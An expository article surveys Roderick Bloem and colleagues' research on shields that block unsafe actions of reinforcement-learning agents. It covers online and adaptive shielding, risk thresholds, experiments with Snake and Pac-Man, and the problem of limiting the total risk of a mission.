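# Roderick Bloem's work on online and adaptive shielding

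## What is a shield, and why compute one while the system is running?

A shield is a program that checks the actions of a learned controller while the controller runs, and blocks or replaces those that carry too much risk or cost. It needs a model of the environment and a stated requirement, such as "the robot never hits anything". Roderick Bloem has been a full professor of computer science at Graz University of Technology since 2008, according to TU Graz's *Roderick Bloem* page. He helped to introduce shields in 2015, and later worked with Bettina Könighofer, Stefan Pranger, Martin Tappler and others to develop two kinds that do some or all of their computing while the system runs.

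### A robot in the corridors

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and over many rounds the agent settles on a policy, a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions are harmful. Penalties help only in part, because the agent has to incur a penalty before it can learn from it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, that even after training, an agent acting on the best of its knowledge has no guarantee against unsafe actions.

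*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a service robot that inspects machines in a factory. Transporters move through the same corridors, some of which are too narrow for two vehicles. A Markov decision process (MDP) can model this. Its states record where every vehicle is and whose turn it is to move. The robot's actions are the corridors it can enter, and each action has a probability distribution over the next state, since nobody knows exactly what the transporters will do. The requirement is a safety property, which means that a bad state is never reached. In this example, a bad state is one where the robot and a transporter occupy the same spot. Safety properties can also involve time, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", where any violation shows up within a finite stretch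 of behaviour. "The robot eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because no finite delay proves that it never will.

Suppose the robot is at a junction and can go north or east (the numbers here are only illustrative). A transporter enters the north corridor from the far end with probability 0.2. If that happens, the robot can continue and certainly collide, or reverse and collide with probability 0.1. A transporter enters the east corridor with probability only 0.05, but the robot cannot reverse there, so any meeting is a collision. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact lowest or highest probability of a collision. To find the lowest, it works backwards from the collisions and assumes the robot takes the safest option at every later choice. The result is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for north and 0.05 for east, so north is safer even though the robot is four times as likely to meet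 a transporter there. A shield that limits the collision probability to 0.03 would block east and allow north.

The same calculation works for any finite MDP. Write R(s, h) for the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s within h steps. It is 1 if s is already bad, and 0 if s is not bad and no steps remain. Otherwise:

R(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′, h − 1)

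where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The work grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and h. That sounds cheap, and it is, until one counts the states.

### Before the choice or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) compares two places to put a shield. It can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can come after the agent and replace only its unsafe actions with safe ones. At the junction, the first kind of shield would offer only north, while the second would step in only if the agent chose east, and would then send the robot north. Könighofer and colleagues now call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

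Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent. It is easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, but can be hard to add to those that don't. Post-shielding works with almost any learning algorithm because it overwrites the agent's commands, but a careless version can spoil the learning. For example, if the agent picks east and the shield sends the robot north, the agent credits east with the reward that north earned. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the robot actually took.

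Another remedy is to have the agent rank actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one. In the 2018 version of their shielding paper, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues tried this on a robot in a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path, while the other shielded agents settled on worse ones.

### From traffic lights to probabilities

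*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields to protect hardware designs that are too complex to verify, with no connection to learning. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may take in car sensors, pedestrian buttons and even the weather, and proving anything about it may be hopeless. But only a few properties are critical: the two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not switch from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. A shield for these properties is small and can be built without knowing how the controller works.

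Such a shield must guarantee correctness, which means that the controller and shield together always satisfy the properties. It must also ensure minimum interference, which means that it changes the output only when necessary and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could keep both traffic lights red forever.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where the shield must account for what could happen several steps later. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. The method treats the situation as a game between the agent and the environment. It starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, until there are no more to add. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent out of this set.

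In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93. Computing the shields took less than 7 seconds in each of the paper's experiments. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shield must stay on after training, because an agent has no need to learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even penalizing the agent for choosing those actions doesn't guarantee that its final policy will avoid them.

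This worst-case view treats likely and unlikely events the same. If a transporter could in principle turn up in any corridor, the shield may have to block every corridor. Jansen and colleagues therefore added probabilities, in work first posted in 2018 and published in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Their shield computes the risk of each action, as in the junction example, and blocks an action if its risk is too high relative to that of the safest available action, so at least one action is always allowed, even when all of them are dangerous.

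The risk covers only a finite horizon, a fixed number of steps ahead, because over unlimited time even rare failures become almost certain. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 1% over 10 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. Over a long enough horizon, every action looks about equally risky, so the shield has no basis for choosing between them. Jansen and colleagues also favor a finite horizon because the model only approximates the real world, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. The 2025 article suggests matching the horizon to a practical limit, such as the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

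An unlimited horizon still makes sense if the agent can finish its task or retreat to a place with no risk, because the risk then stops adding up. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an unlimited horizon for an agent that has to cross slippery ground beside lava.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield with a horizon of 10 steps on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the ghosts took the role of the transporters. The win rates below are from 300 rounds of training.

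| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shield made a large difference with one ghost but barely affected the win rate with three or four, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. It still helped the player survive longer, and the average score in the largest maze rose from −129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse with forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 0.16 with no shielding to 0.71.

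### Two weaknesses of a shield computed in advance

The first weakness is computation time, as the time column of that table shows. All the shields so far are offline, which means their designers analyse every state and action the shield covers before the system runs. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a factory with 100 positions, a robot and one transporter give 100² × 2 = 20,000 states, counting whose turn it is. With four transporters, there are 100⁵ × 5, or 50 billion.

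Jansen and colleagues limited this growth in several ways. They left everything about rewards out of the safety model, which for one Pac-Man maze cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also treated each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter within the horizon. The largest maze still took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on a single processor thread. That is tolerable for a game, but the computation has to be repeated for each new maze.

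Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, add that the finished table takes up a lot of memory and that lookups cause delays at runtime. Designers can shrink the problem with a coarser model, but the shield may then block safe actions and keep the agent from finding its best policy.

Online shielding addresses this first weakness. An agent often has no decision to make for a while, as when a robot is halfway down a corridor. Könighofer and colleagues use that time to compute the risk of the actions at the next junction, and they never analyse junctions the robot does not approach. They posted the paper in December 2020 and presented it at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium (NFM) in 2021. An extended journal version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2022.

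The second weakness is that a shield's guarantee holds only if its model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues had already called the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argued that it was unavoidable because nobody can know which actions are unsafe in which state without one. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) deals with models that are wrong or have become outdated. In its example, an accident on a highway pushes traffic onto smaller roads, so the arrival rates in the model of a city junction no longer match the actual traffic. A shield that uses the old rates may overrule the traffic-light controller unnecessarily and make the jam worse.

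Adaptive shielding deals with this by re-estimating the model from observations and replacing the shield at regular intervals. The paper was posted in October 2020 and presented at the American Control Conference (ACC) in 2021. Its shield keeps an average cost low, such as the imbalance between queues at a junction, rather than bounding the probability of a disaster. Jansen and colleagues had earlier used "adaptive" differently, for a shield whose threshold can change during operation while its model stays fixed.

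Neither method removes both weaknesses. The adaptive shield still requires solving the whole of a simplified model again at each update. The online shield assumes that the behaviour of the other vehicles is known. Könighofer and colleagues describe online shielding as applicable to "large, changing, or unknown environments". This is true of the floor plan, which the shield can explore as it goes, but less true of the transporters, because someone has to supply the probabilities with which they choose their routes. If those probabilities are wrong, the computed risks will be wrong too.

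### The authors' assessment in 2025

Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Pranger reviewed the whole approach in their November 2025 Communications of the ACM article and identified two main benefits. A shield built on worst-case assumptions guarantees that the agent never violates the requirement, during or after training, as long as the model is correct. The agent also often learns from fewer samples, because it spends no time in the dangerous parts of the environment.

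An experiment with a simulated delivery drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* supports the second point. Wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5% per step, and the paper compares no shield with shields that allow a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 within 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer crashes, but the two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than either the zero-risk shield or no shield. With zero risk, the drone had to fly all the way around a building that it could otherwise have passed at a modest distance. The paper acknowledges that a strict shield can also slow learning, since an agent may need to see some unsafe states to understand its task.

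A shield's guarantees are always relative to the model. A shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera has recognised the obstacle. Bloem and his colleagues say that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. Five years after the paper on adaptive shielding, they list how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep guarantees in a changing world as open questions.

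Offline computation is still used. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents a tool that automatically generates the model from a grid world, so the user does not have to write or read it. The tool then computes the shield once, before training begins.

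## How does online shielding judge an action before the agent must choose it?

While a robot is in one corridor, online shielding works out which corridors it may enter next. The 2020 paper by Könighofer and colleagues and the 2022 journal version use nearly the same method.

### Locations, tasks and other agents

The model starts from a graph whose nodes are locations and whose edges are single moves between neighbouring locations. The shield controls one agent, called the avatar in the papers. All the others are called adversaries, although an adversary may just be a transporter doing its own job. Every agent carries out tasks, and a task is a fixed sequence of moves, such as travelling the length of a corridor. The avatar can pick a new task only at certain locations, such as junctions, and every task ends at one of these, so once the avatar enters a corridor, it goes through to the other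 end.

The model assumes that the other agents choose their tasks at random. For each agent and each place where it can choose, the designers supply the probabilities of the available tasks in advance. In the earlier offline work by Jansen and colleagues, the probabilities also depended on roughly where the controlled agent was, for example near or far, north or south. In the simpler online model, a transporter doesn't react to the robot. Könighofer and colleagues say that more complex behaviour would be harder to model but would hardly affect the shield's computation.

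Each state of the resulting MDP records the agents' positions, whose turn it is, and which moves remain in every agent's current task. The agents take turns, and a round ends when each has moved once. The horizon h is measured in rounds. The shield builds only the part of the MDP that matters for the next decision.

### One decision, step by step

One of the paper's illustrations is a small grid shaped like the figure 8 on a digital clock. Three horizontal corridors, each four steps long, connect at both ends to vertical passages of two steps. Suppose the robot has just left the middle-left junction for the middle-right one, and a second robot is in the bottom-left corner. Wherever the second robot can choose, it picks each corridor open to it with equal probability, including the one it came from. (These starting positions and probabilities are made up for illustration.)

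The computation begins in the state just after the first robot has chosen its task. That robot's next four moves are fixed, so only the second robot has choices to make until the first arrives.

The shield then works out everything the second robot could do during those four rounds. With probability 1/2 it takes the bottom corridor and ends up in the bottom-right corner. Otherwise it reaches the middle-left junction after two rounds and chooses again. It may follow the first robot into the middle corridor, go on to the top-left corner or turn back to the bottom-left one, each with an overall probability of 1/6. The first robot can therefore arrive at its junction in four situations, which the paper calls the first decision states.

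From each of these, the shield unfolds h more rounds, and now both robots make choices. The first robot can go up, go down or go back the way it came.

Finally, a model checker computes the risk of each task. It fixes the same task t in every arrival situation, finds the lowest probability of a collision in each, and weights the results by how likely the situations are:

risk(t) = Σ p(s) · R(s, t, h)

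Here p(s) is the probability of arriving in situation s, and R(s, t, h) is the lowest probability of a collision within h rounds if the robot takes task t there. The formal definition also includes any collision after the robot sets off and before it reaches the junction, which adds the same amount to the risk of every task (zero in this example).

| Next task | Risk with h = 2 | Risk with h = 4 |
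|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Back | 1/6 | 2/9 |

Going down is dangerous if the second robot is in the bottom-right corner (probability 1/2) and then comes up (1/2), a combined probability of 1/4. Going back is dangerous if the second robot is following, since the two would meet head-on. The way back is four steps long, so with h = 2 the shield covers only half of it. With h = 4 the shield also counts cases where the second robot comes from one of the left-hand corners and enters the corridor at the far end, which add 1/18. This is why Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two adjacent decision states.

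As before, these risks are calculated assuming that the robot makes the safest choice at every later junction. Going up has zero risk at h = 4 only because the robot, once in the top-right corner, can turn away from the second robot wherever it is. A stricter alternative, mentioned in the journal version, would be to assume the most dangerous later choices instead.

The small MDP has no cycles, which makes it quick to solve. Each state includes a counter of completed rounds. Choosing a task fills an agent's empty list of moves. Each move shortens the list and passes the turn to the next agent, and the last agent's move raises the counter by one. Two robots may return to the same two places, but the counter will be higher, so the state will be different. The model checker can start from the last round and work back to the present, calculating each state's value once. In a model with cycles,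 it might have to repeat the calculation until the values settled.

### Which tasks the shield allows

Like the earlier offline shield, the online shield measures each task against the safest one. It allows task t if

δ · risk(t) ≤ the risk of the safest task

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With δ = 0.5, a task may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest task gets through, along with any that tie with it, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A higher δ therefore means a stricter shield, whereas a higher absolute threshold means a laxer one. If the safest task has no risk at all, any δ above zero blocks every task that has some. In the grid example, the robot would have to go up.

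The safest task always passes the relative threshold, because multiplying its risk by a number no greater than 1 can't make it larger, and the model requires every decision location to have at least one task. An absolute threshold λ can block every task, as it would if λ were 0.1 and every corridor had a risk of at least 0.2. The 2020 paper gives this as a reason to prefer the relative threshold. The journal version also permits an absolute threshold, and allows the safest task if the threshold would block them all. The group's current tool, described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, uses an absolute threshold with a similar fallback.

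A relative threshold keeps the robot moving, but it doesn't cap the total risk of a mission. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this with a small counterexample in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

### Recomputing after an observed move

In a second constructed example, a robot is approaching a junction where it can go left or right. Another agent will enter the left corridor with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.3. The two collide if they share a corridor, so these probabilities are the risks of going left and right. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks left because 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 is more than 0.3.

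Before the robot gets to the junction, the other agent turns right. The left corridor now has a risk of 0 and the right corridor has a risk of 1, so the shield should allow left, which it had just blocked, and block right.

The shield's first answer was correct given the information available at the time. It was an average over two situations, in each of which one corridor was safe and the other was certain to end in a collision. The formal definition gives each task a single risk, averaged over all the arrival situations, although the paper's abstract reads as if the shield judged the actions separately in each state the agent might reach. A robot that kept to the first answer would go right and collide 30% of the time, even when the other agent had already shown which way it was going.

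Könighofer and colleagues therefore recompute the shield whenever another agent makes a choice, if enough time remains before the next junction. They present this as an optimisation, but in the two-corridor example it lowers the probability of a collision from 0.3 to zero. Recomputing helps only if the other agent chooses early enough. If that agent is still undecided when the robot arrives, the risk of going right remains 0.3.

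An update can also give the robot more freedom. In the grid example, the shield at first allows only the way up. If the second robot then sets off along the bottom corridor, it can no longer be following the first one, so the way back becomes safe and the shield can allow it. A task with zero risk avoids a collision whatever the other agents choose, so no later observation within the same horizon can make going up unsafe.

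Updates take little computation. The probabilities in the model stay the same and only the starting state changes, so the model checker can reuse most of its earlier results.

### How long it takes in Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other snake does. The snakes move through corridors and can choose a direction at each crossing. The shield has to keep its snake's head from hitting the other snake and, in the journal version, its own body. Each time the snake enters a corridor, the shield computes the risks for the next crossing, and the game displays them in colours from green to red.

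A snake's state is more complicated than a robot's because the snake's body can bend at every crossing it covers. The model stores the head, the tail and the crossings in between, which determine the rest of the body.

Bloem and his colleagues timed 200 shield computations for each setting, with horizons (h) from 10 to 29 and snakes of length 10 and 15. They used the model checker Storm on a computer with a 2.4 GHz Intel i7 processor. Up to h = 17, even the slowest computation took less than a second. At h = 20, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. So if every corridor takes at least a second to cross, the shield can cover the 17 rounds after the next crossing without delaying the snake.

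The time grows exponentially with the horizon. If the worst case triples between h = 17 and h = 20 and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 80 seconds at h = 29. This fits the paper's report that near h = 30 the average is more than 10 seconds and the worst cases take minutes. The paper argues that this could still be acceptable in a factory, where a single task may take minutes.

Longer snakes barely changed the timings, although the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with snake length. Könighofer and colleagues take this as support for their claim that online shielding scales to large environments. The claim is plausible, since the shield analyses only what its snake and the opponent can reach within the horizon. But the timings come from one map with one opponent, and the number of other agents matters more than snake length. In the journal version's analysis,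 the worst-case number of states grows exponentially with the number of decisions that fit within the horizon, and each additional snake multiplies it.

For comparison, the authors cite the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for the largest Pac-Man maze, with a horizon of only 10. This doesn't show how much faster online shielding is, because the two figures come from different games on different computers. Treating the four ghosts separately also made the offline computation much easier than analysing them all at once. More importantly, the six hours cover every decision in the maze, while the online figure of less than a second covers one. The offline computation averaged about 0.07 seconds per model-checker run, so a single analysis was quick there too. The online shield saves time mainly by skipping decisions that never come up.

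The journal version estimates that computing an offline shield for Snake with a horizon near 30 would take days, because there are thousands of decision states and each would need more than 10 seconds. The estimate is reasonable, since 8,640 states at 10 seconds each would take one day on a single processor, but nobody ran the computation.

An offline shield also has the advantage that it is computed once, and every later training episode can use the same table. An online shield has to compute again at each decision of each episode. For a real robot driving along a corridor, this adds no delay because the computation runs while the robot is moving. In a simulator that could run much faster than real time, the computation may slow down training.

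### When the method can be used

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long a computation may take, so the agent can reach a junction before the shield has finished. They therefore restrict the method to settings where the agent can do something harmless in the meantime, such as wait. They also advise that the average time between decisions should exceed the average time for the analysis. But the risk calculation doesn't account for waiting. The shield computes the risks for the moment the agent arrives, and the other agents keep moving while it waits, so an agent that has waited for several rounds needs a new computation.

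Online shielding also requires decisions to be infrequent. If the agent could choose at every step, it would have almost no time to compute between choices, and the number of branches within the horizon would grow sharply. The method therefore suits a delivery robot in a building with long corridors, but is a poor fit for a car that adjusts its steering many times a second.

Someone must also supply probabilities for how the other agents behave. These can come from expert knowledge or from observation, for instance by watching the agents in a small environment and applying the results to a larger one. In the two-corridor example, if the other agent goes right 70% of the time rather than the assumed 30%, the shield sends the robot into the more dangerous corridor. Recomputing after an observed move would correct this mistake only if the other agent commits to a corridor before the robot arrives.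 The method does not update the probabilities themselves, even when observations repeatedly contradict them.

The last condition is that the shield must have everyone's current position. If the other agent's right turn is reported late, the robot again gets the outdated answer. Bloem and Könighofer studied such delays with other colleagues, but for a different kind of shield. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes a shield offline and without probabilities, as a game against the worst possible behaviour of the environment. The shield has the last reported state and a list of the actions the agent has taken since, and it permits only actions that are safe wherever the others may have moved in the meantime. In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, with cars at an intersection and pedestrians at a crosswalk, the shield made the car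 brake earlier as the delay grew, and no collisions occurred in the tested scenarios. For the intersection, computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of half a second and 167 seconds for a delay of one and a half seconds. The extra caution also made the agent less effective. In a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, a delay of three steps cut the average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of interventions from 90.9 to 122.0. The paper leaves shields that handle both delays and probabilities to future work, and Cano's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), still treats the two in separate chapters.

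## Does online shielding make an agent safe?

In tests with the game Snake, a strict online shield prevented every collision while it was on, but it was less successful at teaching the agent to avoid collisions without the shield. Its threshold also limits only the risk of each decision, not the risk of a whole mission.

### Learning Snake with a shield

Könighofer and colleagues first trained a simple agent with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent earned 10 points for an apple and 50 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. The shield looked 15 rounds ahead and allowed only the safest corridor (δ = 1). The shielded snake lost no training games to a collision, and its rewards were high from the start. The comparison during training makes the shield look somewhat better than it is, because the agent explored by choosing at random 60%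 of the time, and an unshielded snake that moves like this will crash often, whatever it has learned.

After training, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 test games, and the agent trained without a shield won 54. The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the shielded agent had learned a better policy. The shield stayed on during the test, so it could prevent collisions no matter what the agent had learned. The agent could hardly have learned to avoid the other snake, since its only information was the distance to the next apple. Könighofer and colleagues don't say whether the agent trained without a shield had one in the test. If it had none, the result mainly compares playing with a shield to playing without one.

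### Taking the shield away

The 2022 journal version goes further and tests the learned policies without a shield. It uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates. The network received the map, both snakes and the apples as input, so it had what it needed to learn about collisions. Each agent trained for 270,000 steps under one of two reward schemes:

- The conservative scheme paid 30 points for an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and took away 100 for a loss or a tie. Cutting off the other snake earned nothing.
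- The reckless scheme paid only 10 for an apple but 100 for any win, with −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. It encouraged the snake to win by cutting off its opponent, which meant getting close to it.

Under each scheme, Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents. One had no shield, one had an ordinary shield with an absolute threshold of 0.01, and two had "informed" shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5. An informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each action it blocks. With an ordinary shield, a blocked action never leads to a penalty, so the agent may go on rating it as highly as a safe one. The informed shield is meant to teach the agent to avoid unsafe actions without letting it crash.

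All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. Agents with the strict threshold of 0.01 did slightly worse than those with 0.5, because the shield kept the snake away from apples that carried even a small risk, which gave the opponent time to finish its own.

Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused the training and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. Now the agents that had trained without one did better, and most of the shielded agents caused more collisions than they did. The strict informed shield helped the conservative agent, whose collisions fell markedly, but it was less effective with the reckless one. The reckless agents then played 1,000 final games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to 0.01:

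| Shield during training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary, 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed, 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed, 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Shielded snakes lost only when their opponent ate all its apples first, never through a collision. With the shield off, the agent trained with an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield, and training with the informed shields closed only part of that gap.

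Könighofer and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the weakness of the informed shields. An unshielded agent gets its penalty right after the move that causes the crash. An informed shield penalizes a move that could lead to a crash later, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is. Another possible reason is that the shield keeps the snake out of dangerous positions, so the network never learns how to get out of them. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

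The authors conclude that the shield must stay on when the agent is in use, as Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued for shields without probabilities. This also applies to agents trained without a shield, since the best of them still failed to win 130 of its 1,000 unshielded games. The table also suggests that if crashes during training do no harm, as in a simulator, designers could train without a shield and add one afterwards. In this game, the agent trained without a shield did as well as the others with the shield on and best with it off, which would matter if the shield ever failed. Shielding during training is most useful when crashes at that stage do harm.

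### What a threshold lets through

The deep Q-learning tests used absolute thresholds, while the standard rule in online shielding is relative. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the relative rule at δ = 0.5 with an absolute threshold of 0.1, with the safest task as the fallback.

| Risk of the safest task | Highest risk allowed, δ = 0.5 | Highest risk allowed, absolute threshold 0.1 |
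|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The relative threshold is strictest where there is least danger. If one corridor is perfectly safe, the robot has to take it at any δ above 0, even if it is a long detour and the direct route has a risk of one in a million. If the safest corridor has a risk of 0.4, the robot may choose one with a risk of 0.8. Könighofer and colleagues suggest temporarily setting δ to 1 in critical situations, which would force the robot to take the safest corridor, but someone has to define what counts as critical. The absolute threshold with its fallback makes this switch automatically.

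Heck and colleagues prove that when the goal is to limit total risk, a relative threshold can block acceptable actions and allow unacceptable ones. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the robot chooses once between two routes. If their risks are 0 and 0.2, both are acceptable, but the shield blocks the second. If their risks are 0.2 and 0.3, the second exceeds the limit, but a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it.

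Both kinds of threshold also leave out risks beyond the horizon. A corridor with no risk for 15 rounds may lead to a spot where every exit is dangerous in round 16. Könighofer and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

### How small risks add up

Even a sensible threshold for each decision does not limit the risk of the whole mission. An example from Heck and colleagues has three stages and limits the total risk to 20%. At each of the first two stages, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does.

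At the first stage, the shield calculates the risk of the dangerous action as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, because it assumes that the agent will take the safest action at the second stage. This is below 0.2, so the shield allows the action. If the agent survives, the same calculation gives 0.19 at the second stage, and the shield allows the dangerous action again. An agent that takes the dangerous action at both stages has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A relative threshold of 0.5 would also allow the action both times, because 0.5 × 0.19 is 0.095, which is less than the safest action's risk of 0.1.

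The problem arises because the shield assumes at every decision that the agent will make the safest choices later, but never makes it do so. The stricter calculation mentioned in the journal version assumes the most dangerous later choices instead, which would solve the problem in this example. The shield would block the first dangerous action, with a calculated risk of 0.271, and allow the second, at 0.19, so the total would stay under the limit. But it would often block far more than necessary, since few agents always choose the most dangerous action.

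The Snake results are consistent with this. A limit of 1% per decision allows a total risk of up to 39% over 50 decisions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), but the agents played 4,000 final games with that limit and never lost to a collision. They probably rarely took corridors with a risk just under 1%. In an environment with many such small risks, the same limit could lead to much worse results.

### The case for ignoring past risk

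Bloem and his co-authors know about this problem and accept it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they discuss an agent that can repeatedly choose between a safe action A and a risky action B. The chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. The agent is now at its second decision and wants to take B. The shield could follow one of three rules:

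1. Allow B, because the agent can still meet the limit from here by always taking A afterwards.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not take it at the first decision.
3. Never allow B.

The paper adopts the first rule. It rejects the third because in many environments that rule would block every action, even when safe policies exist. The second would enforce the limit, but the paper argues that such rules tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they count past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong. It acknowledges the "clear downside" of the first rule, which is that an agent can take B at every step and break the limit.

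Their argument makes sense for a single robot in the middle of its mission. Once it has got through a dangerous corridor, only the risk ahead matters. But past risks matter to someone responsible for a fleet, because the robots already lost still count. If 1,000 robots each go through the three-stage example and take every risk the shield allows, about 271 of them will meet with disaster, although the limit was supposed to keep the number to about 200. So the first rule suits a requirement about the next few steps, but it cannot guarantee that a limit on risk will hold over whole missions.

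Ease of computation remains a common reason for ignoring past risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) ignore it "for tractability" in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They acknowledge that an agent may still reach states where no action meets the threshold. In those states, their shield allows only actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's risk.

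### Can a shield limit the total risk?

Heck and colleagues show that for any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with agents that already respect it. For a limit of zero, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both.

The proof uses a very small environment in which a robot enters the left or the right room with equal probability. Each room has a safe button and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A robot that would press the fatal button only in the left room has a risk of exactly 0.5, so the shield must not interfere with it. The same goes for a robot that would press it only in the right room. The shield must therefore allow the fatal button in both rooms. But then it also allows a third robot to press the fatal button whichever room it enters,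 which gives that robot a risk of 1. In the left room, the shield can't distinguish the first robot from the third, because they differ only in what they would have done in the right room.

Heck and colleagues therefore designed several shields that take the history into account. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, compared with always playing safe, and assumes that the agent would have played safe on every path it did not take. In the three-stage example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.1, the difference between the limit of 0.2 and the unavoidable risk of 0.1. The first dangerous action uses 0.09 of this allowance, and the second would use another 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. This shield never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but in the two-room example it lets the third robot through.

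The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the paths not taken. It always enforces the limit, but it blocks the fatal button in both rooms. In practice, it is about as strict as a classical shield.

A third design starts by allowing only the safest actions and then considers the agent's other choices one at a time. It permits a choice if the total risk would stay within the limit even if the agent behaved as dangerously as the shield would then allow. In the two-room example, it permits whichever fatal button it considers first and refuses the other. The result depends on the order, so an unimportant choice considered early can use up so much of the allowed risk that a more useful one is refused later.

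The researchers can build this shield from recorded behaviour or while the agent is running. They call the second version "online", but Könighofer and colleagues use the word differently. The second version changes only between episodes, so it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. If it changed during an episode, the guarantee would fail, because the shield could permit the fatal button in whichever room the robot entered.

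In one experiment, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. The agent was greedy, meaning it pursued reward and ignored safety. The limit on the total risk was 0.2.

| Shield | Total risk | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | all |
| Additive threshold | 0.479 | about 100% |
| Relative threshold | 0.000 | 77.1% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 0.097 | 90.8% |
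| Built online, between episodes | 0.062 | 87.0% |

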